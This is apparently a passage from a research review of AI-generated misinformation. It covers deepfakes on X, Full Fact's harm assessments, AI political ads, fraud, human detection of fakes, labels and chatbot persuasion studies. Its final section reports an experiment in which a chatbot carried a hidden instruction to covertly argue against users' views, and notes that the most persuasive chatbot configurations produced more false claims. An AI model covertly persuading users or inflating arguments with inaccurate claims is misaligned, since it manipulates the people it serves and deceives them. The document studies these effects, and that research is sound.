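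AI-made text is not necessarily false. The 24 percent includes accurate pages that a chatbot only polished, such as a roofing contractor's, but not hoaxes that people wrote unaided. The sample includes many ordinary businesses, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. It excludes pages with very little text and pages that require a login, which rules out much of social media.

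### Misleading pictures on X

Volunteers on the social network X can write corrections to posts through a system called Community Notes. X shows a note under the post only if volunteers with different political views agree that it is helpful. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected more than 150,000 notes, written between January 2021 and January 2026, on misleading images and videos. They sorted the posts into categories using keywords in the notes and an AI model that examined the pictures. When they checked 600 of the labels by hand, 87 to 95 percent were right, depending on the category.

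| Type of misleading post | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with a misleading caption or context | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-made | 16.3% | 12.8% |

AI made about one in seven of the items in the table, across both formats. This fits Simon and Altay's observation that a false caption on a real picture is often good enough. But AI's share rose over the five years the table covers, with jumps around the release of new image and video generators, so the share today is probably higher than the average.

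AI-made posts were also more likely to go viral than misleading posts overall. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if it was in the top 1 percent that month for likes, reposts and replies combined. AI's share of viral misleading images was 1.56 times its share of all misleading images, and for videos the ratio was 1.25. At that rate, if AI made 16 of every 100 misleading images, it would make about 25 of every 100 viral ones. However, AI-made posts drew relatively more likes and fewer reposts and replies than miscaptioned ones. People can like a picture because it is funny or flatters their side, so a like is weak evidence that they believed it.

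Among videos that received a note, the median wait for the first one was 11.3 hours for AI-made videos and 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones. By then an average post has lost most of its audience, if Farid is right that half the attention is gone within 90 seconds. But volunteers agreed on a verdict for at least one note on 36 percent of the AI-made videos with notes, compared with 30 percent of the miscaptioned ones.

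A fake that no volunteer recognises gets no note, so the most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing from these figures. The figures also exclude posts that had been removed by X or by the people who posted them.

### Which fakes could do harm

In Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), Joseph O'Leary reports that AI-made falsehoods are now nearly a quarter of everything the British charity checks. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study done with the University of Westminster, examines 112 items that Full Fact checked between January 2025 and March 2026 and in which AI had, or may have had, a role. Such items made up 24 percent of the charity's fact checks in that period, up from 8 percent a year earlier.

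The fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 items, and almost certain in another 13. In the rest they thought it likely or possible, or didn't assess it directly. Experts often can't tell, for example, whether an audio clip was made with AI or by a skilled impersonator. The certain cases made up about 7 percent of what Full Fact checked, or 10 percent with the almost certain ones included.

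To judge which items could do harm, the researchers used a model that Peter Cunliffe-Jones of the University of Westminster had developed from 250 earlier examples of false information. It does not count a false belief as harm in itself. Somebody must act on the belief, or change an attitude in a way that leads to action, and a person, a group or society must suffer an injury that others can verify. The fact-checkers put a series of questions to each item, and it dropped out at the first "no":

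| Question | Items that dropped out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is it false in a way that matters? | 17 | A fake image of Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, in US custody, when the US really was holding him |
| Could acting on it have serious consequences? | 19 | A sports car untouched by the Los Angeles fires |
| Do enough people believe it? | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, which most people who commented recognised as fake |
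| Can believers act on it, and might they want to? | 6 | A hurricane video that people far from the storm believed |

That removed 66 items, or 59 percent. The other 46 had the potential to cause or contribute to specific harm. A larger group of 94 gave a substantially false or misleading picture of events, but many of these could not have had serious consequences.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues sorted the possible harms into eight fields: unrest and vigilante violence, serious abuse, financial loss, damage to health, less cooperation with the police and courts, weaker support for climate policy, belief in harmful conspiracy theories, and wider changes in political attitudes. One of the most worrying items was an AI-made image of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, which posts presented as a "migrant mob". Elon Musk shared it, and it received more than 1.7 million views. Nobody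 had attacked the hospital, and the researchers do not link the image to any violence. They rate it as dangerous because similar rumours about outsiders have helped to set off violence before.

After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia, an AI-made image posted online appeared to show Arsen Ostrovsky, who was injured in the attack, smiling while a woman put fake blood on his face. Replies accused him of staging his injuries, and some contained antisemitic abuse and threats.

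View counts were a poor guide to danger. Twenty-two items had at least a million views each, but more than half had little or no potential for specific harm. A fake video in which the Conservative politician George Freeman announced he was joining a rival party had only about 2,000 views online, yet it came up in Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament. The view counts are also incomplete because platforms give researchers limited data.

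The model makes judgments more consistent but still depends on them. Doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who tested it warned that predicting the effects of false information is so complex that results can be inconsistent. The Full Fact team responded by having its findings reviewed against a common standard. Estimating how many people believe an item is especially hard because people who comment on a post may not resemble those who scroll past. For slow changes in attitude, the study relies on evidence that repetition makes claims seem truer and on a few long-term studies of the media, which it acknowledges are rare.

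### Why fact checks can't give a rate for the internet

Fact-checkers choose claims selectively. Full Fact looks for claims that are widely shared, could hurt people, matter to public debate or illustrate a common trick. It also checks posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged, and it tends not to publish inquiries that reach no conclusion.

Fact-checkers' choice of which posts to examine can greatly distort AI's apparent share of falsehoods. Suppose 10,000 false posts circulate, and AI made 500 of them, or 5 percent. If fact-checkers examine one in 10 of the AI fakes, because they are new and striking, but one in 50 of the others, they publish 50 checks of AI fakes and 190 of everything else. AI then accounts for 21 percent of the checks.

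The rise from 8 to 24 percent may therefore reflect both more fakes and more interest in them. Better detection tools may also have contributed. In 13 of the 112 items, the only watermark fact-checkers could find was Google's invisible SynthID, and without it they might have suspected AI in fewer cases. But the Community Notes data, which come from different people using a different method, also show growth in AI-made posts, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

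The same selection affects the finding that 41 percent of the items could do harm. Full Fact looks for dangerous claims, so the share among all AI-made falsehoods is probably lower. The study also didn't compare the items with fakes made without AI, so it can't show whether AI made the harm worse. More than half of the items misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or said, and many were fake announcements about the cost of living or personal freedom, such as a £750 fine for using the heating after 9pm. People could have spread that story with a plain text post.

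### From the 2024 elections to the 2026 midterms

Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes from 2024 that Wired magazine had gathered from around the world. They judged that half were not meant to deceive, and that content similar to the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. The collection leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, but PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, also concluded that AI did not play an outsized role in misinformation that year. Liars still relied mainly on staged pictures and real ones presented misleadingly.

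In the 2026 midterms, American campaigns paid to show AI-made content to voters. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 advertisements that AI had generated or enhanced, with just under $80 million spent on them, up from 33 advertisements and about $20 million in May (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 16 October its count was 220 advertisements and at least $137 million, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

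After the vote, Deck (2026) reported that political campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle. That implies less than about $62,000 for 2024, too little to buy much television advertising. Campaigns may have avoided AI almost completely in 2024, or observers may have looked for it less carefully, and the comparison doesn't show which.

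AI-made advertisements still accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of spending on campaign advertisements, depending on which figures one compares. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put total spending above $7 billion by late October, while Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) reported an estimate of more than $10 billion from the tracking company AdImpact. Most of this money pays for airtime, which AI does not make cheaper.

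The project's researchers regard their tally as an undercount. They find the advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and no federal law requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. Michael Franz, one of the directors, says in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. One deepfake it caught shows a Republican candidate for governor of Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back.

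By September, Republican candidates and groups had sponsored 80 percent of the advertisements found, and Democratic ones 11 percent. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the count includes only AI use that journalists and researchers could recognise. If one party used AI mainly for backgrounds or voice-overs, few of its advertisements would be counted.

The tally also doesn't separate deception from decoration or obvious caricature. In one of Ken Paxton's advertisements against James Talarico, an AI-made Talarico sits at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis. His words draw on things the real Talarico had said, but the scene is absurd, and a notice about AI appears after 20 seconds. An advertisement about New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, is easier to mistake for real footage. It shows her walking with the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and telling him not to say "affordable". The scene never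 happened, and the advertisement carries no notice, according to *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026). In the September count, 69 percent of the advertisements had no such notice, and they accounted for 78 percent of the spending.

The advertising tally and the Brennan Center's chatbot tests don't measure how many fakes spread through ordinary posts and private messages. Even less is known about how fakes affect votes. Dale Leal wrote in late October that the effect on the election was yet to be seen, and the spending totals published since then don't measure it.

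Comparing places that saw AI-made advertisements with places that didn't would be misleading, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close result. If a party did worse where it ran them, it may have run them there because it was already struggling. A fair test would need a campaign to show AI-made advertisements in some areas and ordinary ones in others, chosen at random. The earlier field experiments on campaign contact and advertising found an average effect of zero, so a large effect is unlikely unless AI-made advertisements persuade much better than ordinary ones.

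### Fraud

A fake that persuades only one person in 20,000 will hardly ever change an election, but it can be very profitable as a scam. If a million people see the scam and each victim loses £1,000, 50 people lose £50,000 between them.

The Full Fact study includes a case of this kind from December 2025. A fake BBC article claimed that police had arrested Martin Lewis, a well-known British personal finance expert, for encouraging his followers to use a cryptocurrency trading platform. The article named and promoted the platform, and some people who replied seemed ready to sign up. In another case, a video used an AI-made copy of a real public health expert to sell supplements to menopausal women. Buyers of such products can lose money and may put off treatment that works.

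Official figures do not show how much online fraud involves AI. Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, but that total covers all kinds of internet crime and does not separate the cases that used AI. The role of AI is clearer in some individual cases. Hong Kong police reported in early 2024 that an employee of a multinational company had paid out about HK$200 million ($25 million) after a video call in which deepfakes impersonated the employee's colleagues.

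Even a complete count of scams that used AI would overstate the harm AI has added, because some of the victims would have fallen for an older trick. Fraudsters were using Lewis's name and photograph in fake advertisements before ChatGPT existed, and he sued Facebook over them in 2018. To estimate the extra losses, investigators would need to record whether each victim saw or heard an AI-made fake, and compare how often similar scams succeed with and without one.

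## Whether AI content makes people distrust what is true

Fakes can do harm even if they fool nobody, because people who know that any picture might be AI-made may stop believing real ones. How much harm this does depends on how often people mistake real things for fakes and whether those mistakes drive them away from reliable sources.

### How well people tell real from AI-made

*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people detected high-quality deepfakes no better than chance. It covers studies found up to October 2024. The average for audio was 62 percent, but the likely range of 38 to 83 percent includes chance.

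Results of single tests differ widely, partly because researchers choose items of different difficulty. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes a test in which 50,444 people correctly classified 76 percent of AI-made photographs and 74 percent of real ones. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 images chosen to be difficult, and 165 users classified only 54 percent correctly. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 percent of the time. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people did significantly better than chance with both faces and voices.

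Tests that report accuracy on real and AI-made items separately are more useful here. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) showed 87 people real clips and clips from three kinds of AI video tool. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged nearly 18,000 videos, about a tenth of them real. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) covers images of everyday life and more unusual scenes.

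| Test | Real items judged real | AI items judged AI |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 50,444 people | 74% | 76% |
| Everyday images | 80% | 58% |
| Unusual images | 79% | 40% |
| Crisis videos | 72% | 60% |
| Videos, 87 people | 64% | 57% (43–79% by type of tool) |

Sarfraz's team reports that viewers were consistently biased towards assuming videos were AI-made, but the averages don't show this. Viewers called 36 percent of the real clips AI-made and missed 43 percent of the AI clips. They did often mistake real nature footage for AI.

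Errors about real items matter more outside the laboratory, where real videos are far more common. Suppose 5 of every 100 videos in a feed are AI-made, and a viewer judges them as accurately as the reviewers of the crisis videos, who called 23 percent of real footage AI-made. The viewer would catch 3 of the 5 fakes but also mistake about 22 of the 95 real videos for fakes. Roughly seven of every eight videos the viewer judged fake would be real.

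Few people inspect every video this way. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people spontaneously questioned what others told them less than 10 percent of the time. The calculation describes what could happen if fear of AI led them to judge everything by eye.

People who could always spot AI images could still be fooled by a real photograph with a false caption, which remains the most common kind of misleading picture. They might also reject an accurate report because an AI image illustrates it.

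### Warnings about AI

Tulin and colleagues tested whether information about AI makes people more discerning or only more suspicious. In November 2023 they randomly divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another watched a video on making art with the same tools. The control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures and said whether each event had happened. Four headlines were true, and four were false and made with AI.

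The disinformation video raised people's odds of calling an item fake by 16 percent, or nearly four more items in every hundred if they would otherwise have called half of them fake. They became more likely to doubt both true and false items, and no better at telling them apart. Most viewers wrote that the video scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore".

The evidence for the shift is modest. When the researchers calculated each person's general tendency to answer "fake", the three groups did not clearly differ. The art video had a smaller effect than the disinformation video, and it could be due to chance. But the two effects did not clearly differ, so a reminder of what AI can do may be enough to raise some doubt. The disinformation video resembled the warnings in news reports and gave no tips on spotting fakes, so the result is relevant to those warnings but not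 to teaching that includes such tips.

Similarly, in earlier experiments reviewed by Tulin and colleagues, warnings about misinformation lowered belief in true news as well as false news. A stronger claim is that alarm about disinformation makes people less satisfied with democracy. The Canadian experiment didn't ask about democracy, and people calling a few more quiz items fake is weak evidence for such an effect.

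### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

People who lose trust in news do not necessarily read less of it. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* with readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people took one of two randomly assigned quizzes. In the AI quiz, they saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-made. In the control quiz, they saw three pairs of real pictures and had to name the countries shown.

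People got 88 percent of the control questions right but only 28 percent of the AI questions. Each AI question had four possible answers (left, right, both or neither), so guessing would have scored 25 percent. The quiz therefore showed most readers that they couldn't tell what was AI-generated.

Concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Readers had started near 5.5, so there was little room for a larger rise. Trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations on an index of six outlets and platforms. Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung itself fell by only 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

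The researchers could also see what about 6,000 of the participants did afterwards. Daily visits to the newspaper's pages rose by 2.5 percent over the next three days, or about one extra visit per reader every nine days. The increase came from heavy readers, while light readers' visits did not change. After five months, subscriber retention was 1.1 percent higher among those who had taken the AI quiz.

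Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which readers want accurate information and choose among sources that all make errors. AI adds errors everywhere, but a careful newspaper can filter some of them out. Suppose a reader rates the unreliability of the newspaper at 1 and that of a social media feed at 4, and AI adds 0.6 to the newspaper and 3 to the feed. Trust in the newspaper falls because its unreliability rises to 1.6. But the feed is now at 7, so the newspaper's advantage grows from 3 to 5.4. If the newspaper could not filter errors any better than the feed, the model would predict lower demand for it.

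The explanation fits the data, but others might too. For example, the AI quiz may have been more fun, which brought people back to the site. The researchers checked some of these alternatives and found that the extra visits didn't come through social media, readers didn't click on more articles about AI, and leaving out people who had taken other surveys on the site hardly changed the result.

The retention result depends on a difference of roughly three dozen subscribers among 6,158. About 4 percent of the control group and 3 percent of the AI group cancelled within five months. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping such subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper, but that figure would have been very different if a few dozen subscribers had decided otherwise.

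In slides from July 2026, Campante and colleagues show that the gain in visits shrank steadily and was indistinguishable from zero by the third week, while the gap in cancellations grew between the second month and the fifth. It is a little odd that a four-minute quiz stopped affecting what people read within weeks but kept affecting whether they paid. Perhaps the quiz changed how subscribers valued the newspaper without changing their habits, or chance exaggerated the difference. In a follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026, the researchers found no effect on concern or trust.

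Nearly all the participants subscribed to a newspaper they trusted, so the result is weak evidence about people who trust no news source. Those people may respond to the same quiz by giving up on news. One of the researchers works for Süddeutsche Zeitung, which has a commercial interest in the idea that doubt sends readers to trusted newspapers.

### When readers suspect a real photograph

Süddeutsche Zeitung gained from doubt about other sources, but an outlet may lose if readers doubt its own pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same article from The Conversation, a news site where academics write. Some saw the original agency photograph and others a closely matched AI version, with or without a line identifying the source. The researchers then offered everyone the site's weekly newsletter.

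| Picture with the article | Thought it was AI-made | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real, with agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI, with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without labels, people called the real photograph AI-made about as often as they did the AI image. Which picture people saw made no clear difference to demand for the newsletter. But people who thought the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. That belief may not have caused the difference.

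If suspicion caused that drop, it lowered demand for the newsletter by nearly 5 points among readers who saw the genuine, uncredited photograph, because almost half of them were suspicious. But the researchers could not assign beliefs at random, and readers who already disliked the article may have been quicker to call its picture fake. This is more plausible because people chose whether to take the newsletter before answering the question about the image. That question also had no "unsure" option, so the 47 percent includes people who guessed.

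The labels were randomly assigned, so they offer a partial test. Labelling the AI image made people more likely to believe it was AI-made, and they rated the outlet's accuracy, trustworthiness and quality lower. The estimated effect on newsletter demand was too imprecise to show whether demand changed. There is therefore reasonable evidence that suspicion damages an outlet's reputation, and weaker evidence that it drives readers away. The experiment used only one article and one picture.

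### Calling a true scandal fake

Politicians can exploit such suspicion. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* describes how an Indian politician insisted in July 2023 that embarrassing audio clips of him were AI-made, although research teams agreed that at least one was authentic.

In five experiments, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno showed more than 15,000 Americans real scandals involving four politicians. Some people then read a false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or accused political opponents of a smear. When the scandal was presented as text, the claim raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the 2021 experiment, 44 percent of people who did not read the claim opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who did.

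The tactic worked against video in only one of four comparisons, when the politician blamed opponents in November 2022. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) suggest in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* that this may change as more people learn about deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent between their 2021 and 2022 experiments.

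A later experiment found a liar's dividend for video, meaning that a politician could benefit from falsely calling real footage fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of an American politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology.

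This contradicts the American result less than it seems to, because the comparisons differ. When the evidence was a video, Schiff and colleagues compared a deepfake claim with silence. Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which in this case amounts to admitting to being drunk at work. Their analysis suggests that only about a sixth of the claim's benefit came from people thinking the video was manipulated. Much of the rest may have come from avoiding a confession. The participants, mostly students, also knew neither politician and had nothing at stake.

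Belief in the scandal did not consistently fall in the American experiments either. Some people apparently forgave the politician without accepting the excuse, or wanted an excuse to stay loyal. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that people often mistake authentic scandal videos of their own party's politicians for deepfakes. The excuse may therefore work best on the politician's own supporters, although in the American experiments it also won over some of the other party's supporters.

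None of this requires AI. The dividend was most reliable for written stories, which politicians could call "fake news" long before anyone could generate a video. AI may add a plausible excuse for dismissing audio and video, which used to be the hardest evidence to deny. Neither team found that the false claims lowered general trust in the media, and in another American experiment a fact check could eliminate the politician's gain.

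### Labels and the items without them

Platforms could label AI images to help viewers tell them from real ones, but people might then assume that anything without a label is real. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested both effects in April 2025 on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each saw twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures of events that had not happened as shown. For two of the three groups, the researchers labelled half of the AI pictures, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

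Labels lowered people's belief that the event in a labelled picture had happened. The drop was about 0.27 standard deviations, or 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 1, whichever wording people saw. Labels also raised belief in unlabelled pictures by 0.057 standard deviations, or 0.02 points.

Whether the side effect is harmful depends on which pictures people believe more. Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024 points, which is good because it reduces unfounded doubt. Belief in unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011 points, which could be due to chance. If the 0.011 figure is right, labelling one AI picture offsets the extra belief in about eight unlabelled ones. A platform that labels half of its AI pictures would then do much more good than harm, but one that labels one in twenty might do more harm than good. This assumes that sparse labels have the same side effect as the frequent ones in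 the experiment, which may well be wrong.

Labels can also reduce belief in accurate material. In a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people, an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy made the article seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy. It did not change support for the policy or increase general concern about misinformation. Labels also do not necessarily make arguments less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans found policy messages equally persuasive whether they were labelled as written by AI or by a human expert.

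People use an "AI-generated" label to judge whether the event in a picture happened, although the label only indicates how the picture was made. This worked well in the German experiment, where all the AI pictures were misleading, but it works poorly for a truthful article that a journalist wrote with AI's help.

### Caution that helps, and how long it lasts

Caution is useful when it makes people reject more fakes without rejecting more of what is real, and some training achieves this. In the image tests for *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, a few examples raised accuracy from 42 to 56 percent on AI images and from 78 to 82 percent on real ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a 30-minute lesson in which an expert pointed out patterns in 50 AI-made and seven real images to US government analysts.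 The analysts became better at telling the two apart. Earlier training of this kind had helped people spot deepfakes but not recognise real images.

Such lessons may become outdated quickly, because the analysts trained in 2024, and the generators have since lost many of the flaws an expert could point out then. Advice to check who published a picture should last longer, since it doesn't depend on how the picture looks. The readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung did roughly this when they found they couldn't judge by looking. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines another approach, a Reddit forum whose members judge suspicious images together, though the title suggests this may not work for long.

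Most of these experiments measured effects within minutes, but in a 2021 experiment researchers questioned more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people three times over a week and showed some of them a manipulated video of a politician. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, such videos hurt politicians even when viewers realise they are fake, so caution may not undo all the damage.

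A single warning video or quiz also poorly reflects everyday life, where people hear about deepfakes repeatedly. Repetition could weaken the effect of the warnings, or it could turn a passing doubt into a habit. Tulin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which, because they showed each person only one video.

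## Whether chatbots mislead or persuade the people who use them

Unlike a photograph, a chatbot's answer often has no publisher that a doubtful user can check, and the chatbot can respond to each doubt the user raises. It might mislead people because someone has instructed it to argue for one side, because it gets a fact wrong, or because it agrees with whatever they already believe. Of these, researchers have tested deliberate persuasion most thoroughly.

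### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Each person rated a political statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

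The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by 9.4 points, or 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. They moved opinion 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message a model had written in advance.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and let it choose among at least 12 drafts at every turn. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. A political group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot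 without the help of a large AI company.

Giving the model information about the user, such as age, party and earlier opinions, added only 0.4 points. This fits the earlier experiments with GPT-4, in which tailoring made no clear difference.

The best instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a simple order to be as persuasive as possible, and it beat storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the most persuasive combination of model, training and instruction also produced many more errors:

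| | Average | Most persuasive combination (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The average conversation contained about one false claim, and the most persuasive kind would contain six or seven. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

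False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, false claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of demanding many facts quickly. A model may run out of accurate ones, though the experiments didn't test that explanation.

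A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The best-known trial on false beliefs found a longer-lasting effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. Boissin and colleagues later found that such conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect does not depend on special trust in machines.

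A running review of these trials, cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), found that conspiracy belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine of them. A drop that large would move a typical believer past about 17 of every 100 others.

Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o talk with people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Instructing it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. This suggests that falsehoods matter more here than in Hackenburg's policy debates, where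 there are usually true arguments on both sides.

### A hidden persuader in an everyday assistant

In all these trials, researchers paid people to have a conversation that might change their minds. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when an assistant that people use for other things occasionally slips in an argument.

They emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to try a chatbot the team had built. It could search the web, take voice commands and import a user's preferences from another chatbot, and it ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment, which ran from 5 August to 28 September 2026. Chance decided which of three versions they got:

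- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally.
- For 1,106 people, the assistant had no such instruction.
- For 632 people, the assistant also had no such instruction, but the final survey included one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

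Every participant earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money or AI. AI companies have also taken an interest in the policy, so one of them might plausibly promote it.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
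| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in an imagined yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The likely range for the hidden effect runs from zero to 0.069, and the one-point shift in votes could easily be chance.

About 40 percent of the people whose chatbot was secretly set up to promote basic income never saw it do so, because they seldom raised related topics. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 percent. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end.

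The rarity of the hidden persuader's argument explains only part of its weak effect. Assignment to this chatbot raised the share of people who encountered the argument by 51 percentage points. If encountering it had worked as well as the open conversation, the effect on the whole group would have been about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was 0.034, which, divided by 0.51, gives only about 0.07 for the people the argument reached. The argument was also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income, against 212 in the open conversation. The third of users whose habits gave the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views changed no more.

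The models were persuasive. In a separate test that required people to discuss basic income, DeepSeek moved their opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82.

Although the campaign was mild, people with the hidden persuader rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, with differences of 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. They did not use it noticeably less during the experiment.

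Timing explains part of the tenfold difference between the two methods. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many people had seen the hidden argument weeks before the survey. If the effect of the open conversation faded as GPT-4o's did in Hackenburg's experiment, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 after a month, four times the hidden effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

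The experiment covered one issue, on which opinions should be unusually easy to change. Its users were paid, knew the study might show them persuasive material, and came from the fewer than one in a thousand invited voters who signed up. These conditions probably made hidden persuasion easier than it would be elsewhere, although knowing about the study may have put people on guard. In other ways, the experiment may understate what a determined company could do. The researchers deliberately gave the model a mild instruction, did not train it to persuade, and ran the study for only eight weeks, while someone may use one assistant for years. However, the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

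### Whether survey experiments overstate the danger

Velez and colleagues infer from these results that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy. Their reasoning is sound within limits, because a survey experiment estimates how much a persuasive conversation changes opinion, while the effect on an electorate also depends on how many people have such conversations.

Few people seem to discuss elections with chatbots. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. At the first rate, someone who talked to Claude ten times a week for eight weeks would discuss elections less than once on average. Hackenburg's team noted in 2025 that people may not choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid study.

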